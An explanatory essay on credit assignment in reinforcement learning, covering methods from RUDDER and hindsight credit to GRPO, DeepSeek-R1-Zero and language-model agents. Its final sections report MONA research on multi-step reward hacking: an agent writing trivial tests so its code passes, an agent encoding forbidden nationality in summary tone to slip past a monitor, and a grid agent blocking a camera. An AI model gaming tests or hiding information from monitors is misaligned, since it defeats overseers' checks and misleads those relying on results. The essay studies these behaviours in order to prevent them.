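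The researchers tested agents with one to four levels in small grids and mazes, using tables of values and a single reward at the goal. Agents with more levels generally learned shorter routes, even when compared with ordinary agents adjusted to pass credit equally far back. However, ordinary agents with full eligibility traces were competitive, especially in the small grids, so part of the benefit does not require a hierarchy.

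Agents with a hierarchy often took longer to find the first reward. In an open 20 × 20 grid, agents with one level took 3,064 steps on average and agents with three levels took 8,010. The lower levels had quickly learned to reach whatever state they were given, but the top level was still choosing states at random, so the agents travelled efficiently to states that didn't help them find the reward. In a 10 × 10 maze, two levels took twice as long as one, but four levels cut the time from about 2,500 steps to 1,700. De Vries and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm needs too much memory to be practical, because it learns a separate policy for reaching every state.

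### Why delay makes one-step learning slow

Options and traces both give an action credit because it came before the reward, and usually give it less if it came long before. Some newer methods instead estimate which actions influenced the reward, however long ago they happened.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2019) argued in *RUDDER* that such methods are needed because delay hurts both standard approaches. With Monte Carlo returns, a late reward adds variance to the estimates for every state that might have come before it, and the number of those states can grow exponentially with the delay. With TD learning, the number of updates needed to correct a wrong value can also grow exponentially with the delay.

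This second result is compatible with the four-state example, in which value moved back by one state per episode. The example shows when the reward first affects a state's value, while the second result concerns when that value becomes accurate. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) also states that one-step TD needs a number of episodes only proportional to the length of the task for credit to first reach the first state. The number needed for an accurate estimate depends on the learning rate. The table shows how many episodes it takes for the value of the first state in a row to come within 10 per cent of the true value.

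| Learning rate | Four states | Ten states |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.5 | 12 | 26 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on | about 250 | about 590,000 |

The falling rates satisfy the conditions of Watkins and Dayan's proof, and they make each estimate a plain average of all the targets so far. The targets in the early episodes were zero, because value had not yet propagated back from the next state, and the average gives them as much weight as the later, better ones. A constant rate avoids this problem by gradually reducing the weight of old targets, but its estimates keep fluctuating if rewards are random.

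RUDDER moves the reward to the moment when success became more likely. A neural network with a memory processes each finished episode and learns to predict, at every step, the episode's total reward. Whenever the prediction rises or falls, the agent receives the difference as a reward at that step. Suppose an agent in Key-to-Door takes the key in half of its episodes, and opening the door gives 5 points. Ignoring the apples, the network predicts 2.5 at the start. The prediction jumps to 5 when the agent takes the key, so the agent earns 2.5 points at that step and nothing more for opening the door.

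The redistributed rewards have the same total as the original ones, because a correction at the end makes up for any prediction error, so the best policy is unchanged. If the network predicts perfectly, the expected future reward after every step is zero, so the agent can learn the effect of each action just by averaging the reward that immediately follows it.

Potential-based shaping can't achieve this because it leaves the original reward where it was. To show the difference, Arjona-Medina and colleagues built a 20-step task in which only the first two moves matter. The right moves lose 50 points immediately and earn 150 at the end, while any others earn 50 immediately. RUDDER learned the right moves much faster than shaping did, even though the researchers based the shaping potentials on RUDDER's redistribution.

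Arjona-Medina and colleagues also added RUDDER to PPO, the policy gradient method with a critic, and trained it on 52 Atari games. It finished with a higher score than PPO alone in 29 games and a lower one in 23. The gains were much larger in four games they selected for having delayed rewards. In Bowling, where about 200 frames separate the throw from the points, RUDDER raised the score from 56 to 192. Each score is an average of only three training runs. The overall result suggests that long delays are not the main difficulty in most Atari games. They also warn that errors in the network's predictions can create false rewards.

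### Asking what would have happened otherwise

*Hindsight Credit Assignment*, which Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a network to predict which action the agent took in an earlier state, given what happened later. If an action is more likely given the outcome than under the policy alone, it probably helped to bring the outcome about.

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, express this as a contribution coefficient:

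w(s, a, u) = P(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, P(a | s, u) is the probability that the agent took a given that outcome u came later, and w measures how much a contributed to u. Suppose again that the agent takes the key half the time. If it opened the door, it must have taken the key, so w is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1 for taking the key and 0/0.5 − 1 = −1 for leaving it behind. If the agent picked an apple, the probability that it took the key is still 0.5, so w = 0.5/0.5 − 1 = 0. The policy update multiplies each reward by the corresponding w, so the apples no longer add noise to learning about the key.

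This works only with a suitable choice of u. The original method used the state in which the reward arrived. In the apple room, that state includes whether the agent is holding the key, so when the agent picks an apple with the key in hand, the method wrongly credits taking the key for the apple. The coefficient for the apple becomes 1, and the noise returns. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when every sequence of actions leads to a different state, a close variant of the method is identical to the plain policy gradient.

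Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA) uses the reward itself or learned features of the rewarding object. In a simplified Key-to-Door task with 100 steps between key and door, COCOA with exact coefficients learned to take the key almost immediately, while the state-based method did barely better than the plain policy gradient. COCOA also did better than the alternatives when it had to learn the coefficients. When the treasure behind the door had the same value as one kind of apple, the version based on reward values did noticeably worse because it could not distinguish the treasure from that apple, but the version based on features still worked well.

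Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, found another weakness in COCOA, which applies its coefficients only to later rewards and credits the immediate reward to whatever action the agent took, as the plain policy gradient does. If every step brings a random reward, the noise can overwhelm the useful signal even when the coefficients are perfect. Their method, R-HCA, applies hindsight to immediate rewards too. They prove that its variance is never higher than COCOA's if the only reward comes at the end, though in some other tasks COCOA's is lower.

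Ramesh and colleagues also tested when hindsight helps. In one task, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling fruit, but the paddle freezes after a set number of steps. Catching the fruit earns 1 point and missing it loses 1. Each of the 38 steps before that adds or subtracts a fixed amount, with equal probability. When this amount was 1.5 and the paddle froze after four steps, an ordinary actor-critic failed almost completely and R-HCA did well. When the amount was 0.5, the actor-critic did best for almost every freezing time. It was also far better at Lunar Lander, a standard task in which rewards for speed, tilt and leg contact closely follow actions. They conclude that hindsight helps when many steps of noisy reward separate an important action from its outcome. Otherwise it can do worse, partly because the hindsight network has to keep relearning as the policy changes.

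### When success needs several earlier steps

The Key-to-Door task has one important action. *Contrastive Retrospection* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced versions with up to four keys, separated by long waits, in which the agent succeeds only if it collects every key. RUDDER and the agent that Hung and colleagues designed to send value directly back to a stored memory could both solve the task with one key, but their performance collapsed as the number of keys increased.

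If a task requires four keys and an agent collects each one half the time, it succeeds in one episode in 16. Taking the first key raises its chance only to one in eight, which is difficult to detect by predicting success from each step. Looking back from a success is easier, because every successful episode contains all four keys. Sun and colleagues' method, ConSpec, stores a small number of successful and failed episodes and learns to recognise situations that occur in the successes but not in the failures. It then rewards the agent for getting into those situations. Apart from the extra time needed to find the keys, learning took about as long with four keys as with two.

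ConSpec's rewards can be made potential-based, so that they don't change the best policy. The method requires someone to define which episodes count as successes, and it suits tasks with a few essential steps. Sun and colleagues were surprised that it also helped with Montezuma's Revenge, where it could learn to reach the first reward with only two successful episodes in its memory and no special exploration method.

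Li and colleagues examine more literally what would have happened, by replaying an episode with some actions replaced by others that the policy might have chosen. They keep chance events the same wherever the replay still matches the original. An action's credit is its average effect on the outcome across different combinations of replacements. This separates skill from luck. For example, if the agent takes a branch where a coin toss decides the reward, its later actions get no credit for winning.

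The tests used chains of 5 to 25 steps, where the agent could take a smaller reward and stop at any step. Each run started with one successful episode in memory, so no agent had to discover the final reward. All the earlier methods failed by 15 steps. When combined with a system for replaying the most informative parts of past episodes, the new method kept working on longer chains, though less reliably on the longest. It needed fewer episodes, but each one required 16 simulated replays, so it didn't reduce the total amount of simulation. On long chains, nearly every replay breaks the sequence and earns nothing, which makes the credit estimates noisy.

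### Information that reward never carried

None of these hindsight methods would help an agent that has never had a reward. RUDDER would have no reward to redistribute, COCOA no rewarding outcome to explain, and ConSpec no successes to compare with failures. These methods make better use of information already in the agent's experience by changing how reward passes backward. Similarly, the jumps between states in a hierarchy change how value passes backward once it has reached some state.

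Demonstrations are different because they contain information from people who had already solved the problem. OpenAI's Minecraft agent could learn from video that trees are worth approaching long before it received any reward for a log. Intermediate rewards also contain outside knowledge, even though the agent treats them like any other reward. In the ten-step chain, the potentials mark which states lie on the route, and the 12 milestones do much the same in Minecraft. Salimans and Chen's starting points came from a person who could play the game.

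World models and Go-Explore use another source of information, everything the agent observes apart from reward. An agent in Montezuma's Revenge may receive thousands of rewards of zero in a row, but it can still see on the screen that a ladder leads down and that a skull is dangerous. DreamerV3 learns at every step by predicting what it will see, and Go-Explore uses the screen to recognise new places. Neither needs a person who has solved the task, though both had other help in these experiments. DreamerV3 had milestones, and Go-Explore had a game that could be restored to any point.

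A 2025 result suggests that some of the outside knowledge is less necessary than it seemed. Grace Liu, Michael Tang and Benjamin Eysenbach gave simulated robot arms one difficult goal, such as a block in a particular place, with no intermediate rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. The agents learned which states tend to follow which others, and chose actions that seemed likely to lead to the goal. They learned to move the arm, then to push the block, and eventually to pick it up and place it, although nobody had specified those stages. The method does require someone to specify the finished state in advance, which is easy for a block in a bin but much harder when nobody has yet seen a solution.

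## How does reward shape long behaviour in language models?

Language models start reinforcement learning with an unusual amount of added structure. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. This stage, called *pretraining*, produces a *base model* that can already write something resembling a solution to a maths problem. Reinforcement learning then changes how likely the model is to write one solution instead of another.

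*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes writing as a series of actions. The state is the text so far, and each action chooses the next token and adds it to the text. A reward usually arrives only when the text is complete, so an answer of 10,000 tokens is an episode of 10,000 steps with one reward at the end.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the reward comes from a second network, the *reward model*, which developers train to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In maths and programming, the reward can come from a simple program that checks the final answer or runs the code against tests. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the success of recent training methods to their focus on tasks that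 can be checked this way.

### Comparing whole answers

PPO, long the usual method for language models, trains a critic to estimate the final reward at every token. The critic is typically about as large as the model, which adds a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that it is also difficult to train a critic to be accurate at every token when only the last one receives a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that a model may revise or contradict the start of a long solution, so the final reward is hard to predict from a partial solution.

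*DeepSeekMath* introduced a method without a critic, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets the advantage

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where r is that answer's own reward. Suppose one answer in eight is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each wrong one gets about −0.38. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so training makes all the tokens of the correct answer more likely and all the tokens of the wrong ones less likely. This is a policy gradient with the group's average as its baseline. Two further terms limit the size of each update and discourage the model from drifting far from an earlier version of itself.

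If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a question once in 100 attempts will produce no correct answer in 92 per cent of its groups of eight. This is the same exploration problem as in the chain task, and pretraining usually solves it. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls GRPO the de facto standard for training with verifiable rewards, and notes that rewards are especially rare in subjects or styles of reasoning that are new to the model.

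Giving every token equal credit can work, though Minsky thought the method too weak for hard problems, because misplaced credit averages out over many answers. Suppose half the answers to a question use a technique and succeed 30 per cent of the time, while the other half succeed 10 per cent of the time. In a large group, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the tokens that express the technique get an average advantage of +0.25. A phrase that makes no difference to success gets an average advantage of zero. But the advantage in any single answer is either +2 or −0.5, so the difference becomes clear only after dozens of answers.

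GRPO also avoids bootstrapping, and a comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this matters over long texts. On a set of maths problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO's λ was 0.95, a common setting, but nearly as well when it was 1. With λ at 0.95, a trace falls below 1 per cent of its original size after 90 tokens, so learning about earlier tokens depends almost entirely on the critic's estimates. The final reward reaches every token in full when λ is 1.

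### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek used GRPO in the best-known test of how much a language model can learn from a verifiable reward. The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion adjustable numbers, and skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for separating the reasoning from the answer in the required format, and neither depended on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided reward models in this test because the language model can learn to exploit their mistakes during a long training run, a problem known as *reward hacking*.

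DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. At each step, the model learned from 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in all. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the share of questions it got right in a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the final score to 86.7 per cent. Both final scores are well above the average for human competitors.

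The answers grew steadily longer, reaching thousands of tokens. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when rechecking a step. DeepSeek had not rewarded these habits directly, but they could spread because a correction made anywhere before the final answer can turn a reward of 0 into 1. The reward did not depend on readability, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution. To fix this, DeepSeek trained its main model, DeepSeek-R1, in several stages that included worked examples and other rewards.

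R1-Zero shows that rewarding the final answer can make a model succeed often where it once succeeded occasionally, in episodes of thousands of steps, but it doesn't show that the reward created the reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledges that its pretraining data included a lot of reasoning about maths and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. It thinks this let the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

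### New abilities or better selection?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether this kind of training does more than pick out solutions the base model can already produce. They compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on *pass@k*, the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. This measures reliability when k = 1, and how many questions the model can solve at all when k is large.

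The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers, on competition maths questions that it had not seen in training.

| Training with GRPO | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate on a single attempt, but slightly reduced the number of questions the model could solve at least once in many attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in maths, programming and questions about images, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On the AIME, one 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model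 had also solved.

Yue and colleagues also tested *distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model did much better than its base model, no matter how many attempts both had. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, while distillation can add new ones.

A model might also reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME questions that the base model solved. In five of the six clear cases, they found at least one sound solution. Such checks can miss errors, though. One of the two base-model solutions they print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924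 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the errors cancel. The programming results are stronger evidence, because it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

The evidence that training takes abilities away is also weaker than the evidence that it adds little. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, the trained models solved between 67.0 and 69.7 per cent of the test questions when given 256 attempts at each, and three of the six slightly beat the base model's 69.1 per cent. The larger drop in the table appeared only with longer training. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports a clearer exception, in which a 32B model trained on six kinds of task stayed ahead of its base model on the AIME at every number of attempts tested. The pattern varied with the task and model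 size.

### What longer training adds

Another reply is that most of these training runs were too short, though training for longer doesn't always help. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), one extended run suddenly got worse at programming, and others stopped improving. Training was meant to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself, and the researchers restored progress by periodically replacing that version with a more recent one. *ProRL*, which describes a method for long runs that uses such resets, argued that reinforcement learning can add a lot in areas where pretraining was weak.

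Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), some of whom had helped to develop ProRL, tested that claim in *The Invisible Leash* on 3,404 questions, with up to thousands of attempts at each. The longer-trained of two ProRL models solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside maths, which fits the developers' argument. Some of these differences will be due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in 10,000 attempts may or may not solve it during the test. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and losses were more than three times as common.

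The results varied widely between tasks. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, a ProRL model solved 96 per cent in one attempt and the base model 12 per cent, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model solved 28 per cent in one attempt and the base model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts the base model led by 40 per cent to 30. On three other tasks, the ProRL model still led at the largest number of attempts shown.

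Wu and colleagues also trained the same base model on the same maths dataset, once with worked solutions and once with reinforcement learning. Training on worked solutions maintained or increased the number of solvable questions on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four and increased it on two. On one test, reinforcement learning scored 41 per cent with a single attempt, compared with 36 per cent for worked solutions, but with 256 attempts it scored 55 per cent, compared with 67. This agrees with the distillation result. Worked solutions contain information that a reward for the final answer does not.

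Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so strictly, training never enables it to write something it couldn't write before. By that standard, DQN's tunnelling strategy in Breakout wasn't new either, because random button-pressing could have produced it. Wu and colleagues therefore ask which solutions a model can reach within a stated number of attempts. A solution that goes from one chance in a billion to one in two is new for practical purposes, even if reward only selected among outputs the model could already produce. The experiments suggest that recent training rarely makes changes that large and mostly raises the probability of solutions that already had a reasonable chance.

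Yue and colleagues think pretraining explains both the success and the limit. There are so many possible texts that a model would almost never find a reward without pretraining. But because its attempts follow habits from pretraining, it seldom tries anything very different, and when it does, the result is usually nonsense that earns no reward. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, chose from at most a few hundred moves per turn and could start from random play. Yue and colleagues call for better exploration and for training in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns. Their evidence points to a limit on what current methods achieve with a realistic amount of training, so it bears on the feasibility claim but not on the in-principle claim.

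### Learning to combine skills

A model can produce new behaviour by combining skills it already has. *OMEGA* (2025) tested this by using reinforcement learning to train models on two maths skills separately, leaving out every question that needed both. The models often got more than 69 per cent of questions right on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed on questions that needed both. On questions that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

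These models never received a reward for combining skills. Lifan Yuan, Weize Chen and colleagues gave a model such a reward in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a 2026 conference paper. They first taught the model a set of operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly applying one operation to the result of another. It learned to do this with pairs of operations it had not practised, and with longer chains.

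*Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two models on chains of three to five small algebra problems, where each problem after the first depends on the previous answer. Both models could already solve the individual problems, but only one had also seen worked examples of two-problem chains. That model improved substantially, while the other did not improve at all. The researchers acknowledge that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues.

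Exploration could account for the difference. If a model sometimes completes a chain by itself, it is rewarded, and training can then make it reliable and extend its ability to longer chains. A model that never completes one has no reward to pass backward, even if it can do every part separately. A few examples of short chains may be enough to get such a model to complete some by itself, much as imitation did for OpenAI's Minecraft agent. The experiments do not test this explanation directly.

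*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills was often not enough for the combined tasks. The paper recommends rewarding whole multi-step tasks, such as a sequence of calls to different software tools, instead of training each step separately.

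### One score for a long answer

In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Patel, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy criticised learning from a single final score. If a model makes many attempts at a problem and a few succeed, training reinforces everything in the successful ones, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would instead look back over the solution and work out which parts had gone well. Karpathy still thought reinforcement learning was better than what came before it.

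When one answer in eight is correct, learning whether a given answer succeeded provides about half a bit of information, less than the result of a coin toss, and GRPO spreads that information over thousands of tokens. The criticism is therefore about how many attempts learning takes. The credit is still right on average, as the example with the two techniques showed, so a mistaken step that doesn't help will lose its credit over enough attempts, though R1-Zero needed millions of answers.

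A *process reward* gives the model feedback on each step of its reasoning, while an *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. Developers usually train a *process reward model* to score the steps. According to *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), earlier studies found these models more effective than outcome reward models, particularly in maths, but they are harder to build because a person or a program has to judge every step. *DeepSeekMath* cites an estimate that about 20 per cent of the labels in a carefully prepared set of human judgements were wrong.

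*DeepSeekMath* also tried process rewards with GRPO. Each token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores for the current step and all later steps, so credit still passed backward. This worked better than outcome rewards on two maths tests with a small model. A year later, DeepSeek rejected process reward models for R1-Zero because of reward hacking. Karpathy described a similar problem with language models as judges, where a model learned to write nonsense that its judge scored as perfect.

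Adding up step scores can rank a flawed solution above a sound one. *Stop Summation* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which a step's value is the discounted sum of its own score and those of all later steps. Without discounting, a sound two-step solution with scores of 0.9 and 0.9 would total 1.8, while a three-step solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, where the last step is a fatal error, would total 1.9. *Stop Summation* proposes valuing a solution by its lowest-scoring step instead, which changes the values to 0.9 and 0.1.

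*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses a similar idea to train a process reward model when the only labels are final results. It attributes a failure to the weakest step. The simpler approach of giving every step the label of the whole answer wrongly marks the good steps in a failed solution as bad. With the paper's method, the network has to learn which step is weakest while it learns to score the steps.

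### Estimating the value of a step

Developers can also estimate how good a step is by letting the model continue from it several times. Suppose a model finishes correctly in six of eight attempts from one point in a solution, but in only two of eight after writing the next step. The estimated value has fallen from 0.75 to 0.25, so that step was probably a mistake. Laidlaw and colleagues' GORP algorithm evaluates actions in much the same way.

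*ProcessThinker* (2026) rewards each step according to the share of continuations from it that succeed. The method improved an 8B model on four tests of reasoning about video, and the gains were largest when training put more weight on these rewards than on the final result. It needs no separate reward model, but it takes a lot of computation, since eight continuations from each of 20 steps means writing 160 extra endings for one answer. The estimates are also noisy. With eight continuations and a true success rate of one half, the typical error is about 18 percentage points.

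Chan and colleagues found an easier way to get detailed rewards, using the reward model that already scores the whole answer. This model gives each token an *attention weight*, which determines how much the token contributes to the score. Their method divides the reward among the tokens in proportion to these weights. If the score is 10 and a token has 3 per cent of the attention, the method assigns 0.3 to the step where the language model writes that token. The shares add up to the original score, so the best policy stays the same, as with potential-based shaping. In three tests, training became faster and more stable. Attention shows which words the reward model relied on, but these may not be the words that made the answer good.

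### Agents that act over many turns

Language models now also work as *agents* that search websites, run programs and edit files, seeing the result of each action before choosing the next. One task may take dozens of turns and end in a single success or failure. GRPO gives every turn the same credit. Rerunning a task from the middle is also difficult if the agent has already changed files or sent a message.

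Lang Feng, Zhenghai Xue and colleagues avoided the need for extra continuations in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025). Agents that attempt the same task several times often reach the same situation, such as a page of an online shop. The method finds these repeated situations and compares what the agent did next. If four attempts reach the same page, and the two that choose one product succeed while the two that choose another fail, the first choice gets a positive advantage and the second a negative one. The method adds this advantage for the individual choice to the usual advantage for the whole attempt.

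Compared with GRPO, the method raised success rates by more than 12 percentage points on simulated household tasks and more than 9 on simulated shopping. It adds little computation because it reuses attempts that GRPO already generates. It helps less when situations seldom repeat, as in most open-ended writing. It can go wrong when two visits to the same page have different histories, as in the apple room of Key-to-Door.

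The best current agents can complete very long tasks. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, reports a *time horizon* for each system. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

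METR's result shows that language models can produce long, useful behaviour, but not where that ability comes from. METR tested a finished system, whose ability could come from pretraining, worked examples, reinforcement learning, or the software that gives the model tools and keeps notes for it.

Even training runs that each leave out one ingredient may not fully separate these sources. To make DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek first trained its base model on a small set of worked solutions. R1-Zero had written the original versions of these solutions after learning from reward. Training on them raised the AIME score from 15.6 to 59.0 per cent before the new model had received any reward, so this gain from imitation may also depend on the reward R1-Zero received.

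## What changes when reward is kept from reaching earlier steps?

If reward passed backward produces a behaviour, the behaviour should not appear when later rewards can't reach earlier steps. Researchers can test this by training the same model twice on the same task with the same rewards, letting later rewards change earlier actions in only one run. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison in *MONA* (2025).

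MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a training method meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high return through an undesired plan that needs at least two steps to work. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then do something the sensor would have caught. If disabling the sensor earns nothing by itself, training reinforces it only when the later reward is passed back to that step.

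### What a step gets credit for

Ordinary training credits an action with the whole return that follows it. MONA credits the action at step t with only

rₜ + approvalₜ

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person or another model. No later reward enters the sum, so the discount factor is in effect zero. With a policy gradient, Farquhar and colleagues simply cut each recorded episode into single steps and train on each as if it were a whole episode.

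In Key-to-Door, an agent trained this way would get no credit for picking up the key when it later reached the reward behind the door. It would learn to pick up the key only if an overseer who knew that the key opens the door approved of the action. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this "foresight via reward" in their blog post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, and contrast it with the "foresight via optimisation" that ordinary training produces.

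A step here is whatever the agent does before the environment responds or gives a reward. For a language model, a step can be a whole answer of thousands of tokens. MONA stops reward from passing between answers, but the score for an answer still reaches its first token. David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, told the podcaster Daniel Filan (2025) that reinforcement learning from human feedback is already much like MONA, because developers typically use it to train single answers.

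### Tests that are easy to pass

Two of the paper's three environments used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In Test-driven Development, the model gets a short programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes a program. Another language model scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. The program earns up to 1 point, depending on how many of those tests it passes, minus 0.002 for every character of code. The researchers told the model to write bad code because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

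After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, so it passed every test and was shorter than a program that sorted. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more training reward, but MONA did better on separate tests that the agents never saw.

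The scoring favored cheating. The agent could earn at most 0.1 points for the quality of its tests, but it gained 0.4 if easier tests let its program pass all ten instead of six. Unlike ordinary training, MONA doesn't count that gain as reward for writing the tests.

Filan asked why MONA's agent didn't write trivial tests, since a trivial test can be just as correct as a thorough one. Lindner thought the scoring model probably favoured thorough tests a little, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers had not tried rewarding correctness alone. So MONA removed the pressure towards trivial tests, but the good tests also depended on the agent's existing tendencies and the scoring model's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that both agents tried the cheating strategy during training, so a lack of opportunity does not explain the difference between them.

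### Loan decisions hidden in the tone

In Loan Application, the agent summarises an application, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. In the invented data, the right answer is always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Comparing income with expenses gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitoring model penalises summaries that mention or hint at nationality.

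With ordinary training, the agent scored almost perfectly while its penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It passed on the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. For two applicants who differed only in nationality, it described the same finances favourably for the Welsh woman and doubtfully for the English one. When the researchers switched the nationality on an application but kept the right answer the same, this agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score, which averaged close to 0.4, hardly changed.

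The researchers also gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model and compared its decisions with the agent's. At first, the copy did nearly as well as the agent with ordinary training, so the tone of the summaries alone was enough to sway it. Later the agent did better because it had learned to read its own hints. The early version needed little coordination between the steps, but the reward from the decision still had to reach the summary.

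In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The agent still conveyed nationality through its tone instead of stating it. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention it. Reward from the decision taught the agent to pass nationality on, but the secrecy seems to have come largely from earlier training rather than the monitor.

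### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole, which earns 1 point, and a camera that sees this ends the episode. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in for 2 points. The agent loses 0.01 points per step and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the second box always adds more points than the extra moves take away.

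The grid is small enough to calculate the best behaviour for any *optimisation horizon*, the number of steps over which the agent counts future rewards. Under MONA, which uses a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the cheating appeared only at longer horizons.

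*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final cheating rates for neural networks trained with PPO. Ordinary training produced agents that cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, agents cheated 0 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath took these numbers from data the original team had released and did not repeat the full training, so they are not an independent replication.

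MONA also worked on an agent that had already learned the trick. Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training with an agent that blocked the camera every time. It unlearned the trick and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a new agent needed. A failure to discover the trick can't explain this result, because the agent was already using it when the training began. The approval did give the agent something better to learn, so the result shows the effect of the whole method and not only of blocking later rewards.

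### When approval brings the outcome back

MONA works only if the approval doesn't reintroduce the later reward. If the approval for each action equals the return the agent can expect afterwards, adding the immediate reward gives the action's full value, q, and the agent has the same reason to cheat as before.

Farquhar and colleagues showed this with the loan task. They had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary and used the result as the approval, instead of asking a model for its opinion of the summary. The copy couldn't learn to cooperate with the agent, but it already responded to tone. The agent learned to exploit this, and its decisions depended on nationality again.

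The same problem rules out many automatic ways of scoring steps, such as ProcessThinker's method of counting how many continuations succeed. Even a prediction market could let outcomes affect the reward for earlier steps. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well. The paper generally favours an overseer who predicts how useful a step will be without seeing what the agent does next.

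An overseer's predictions can also fail. Filan described Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that someone might approve the first paragraph of a book because they imagine it selling well, without realising that the finished book will be propaganda. Filan thought the dangerous case was an overseer who foresees the good result but not the bad way the agent will get it. Lindner agreed that this could happen but considered it unlikely in most cases, because the steps that set up a hack usually look strange to people.

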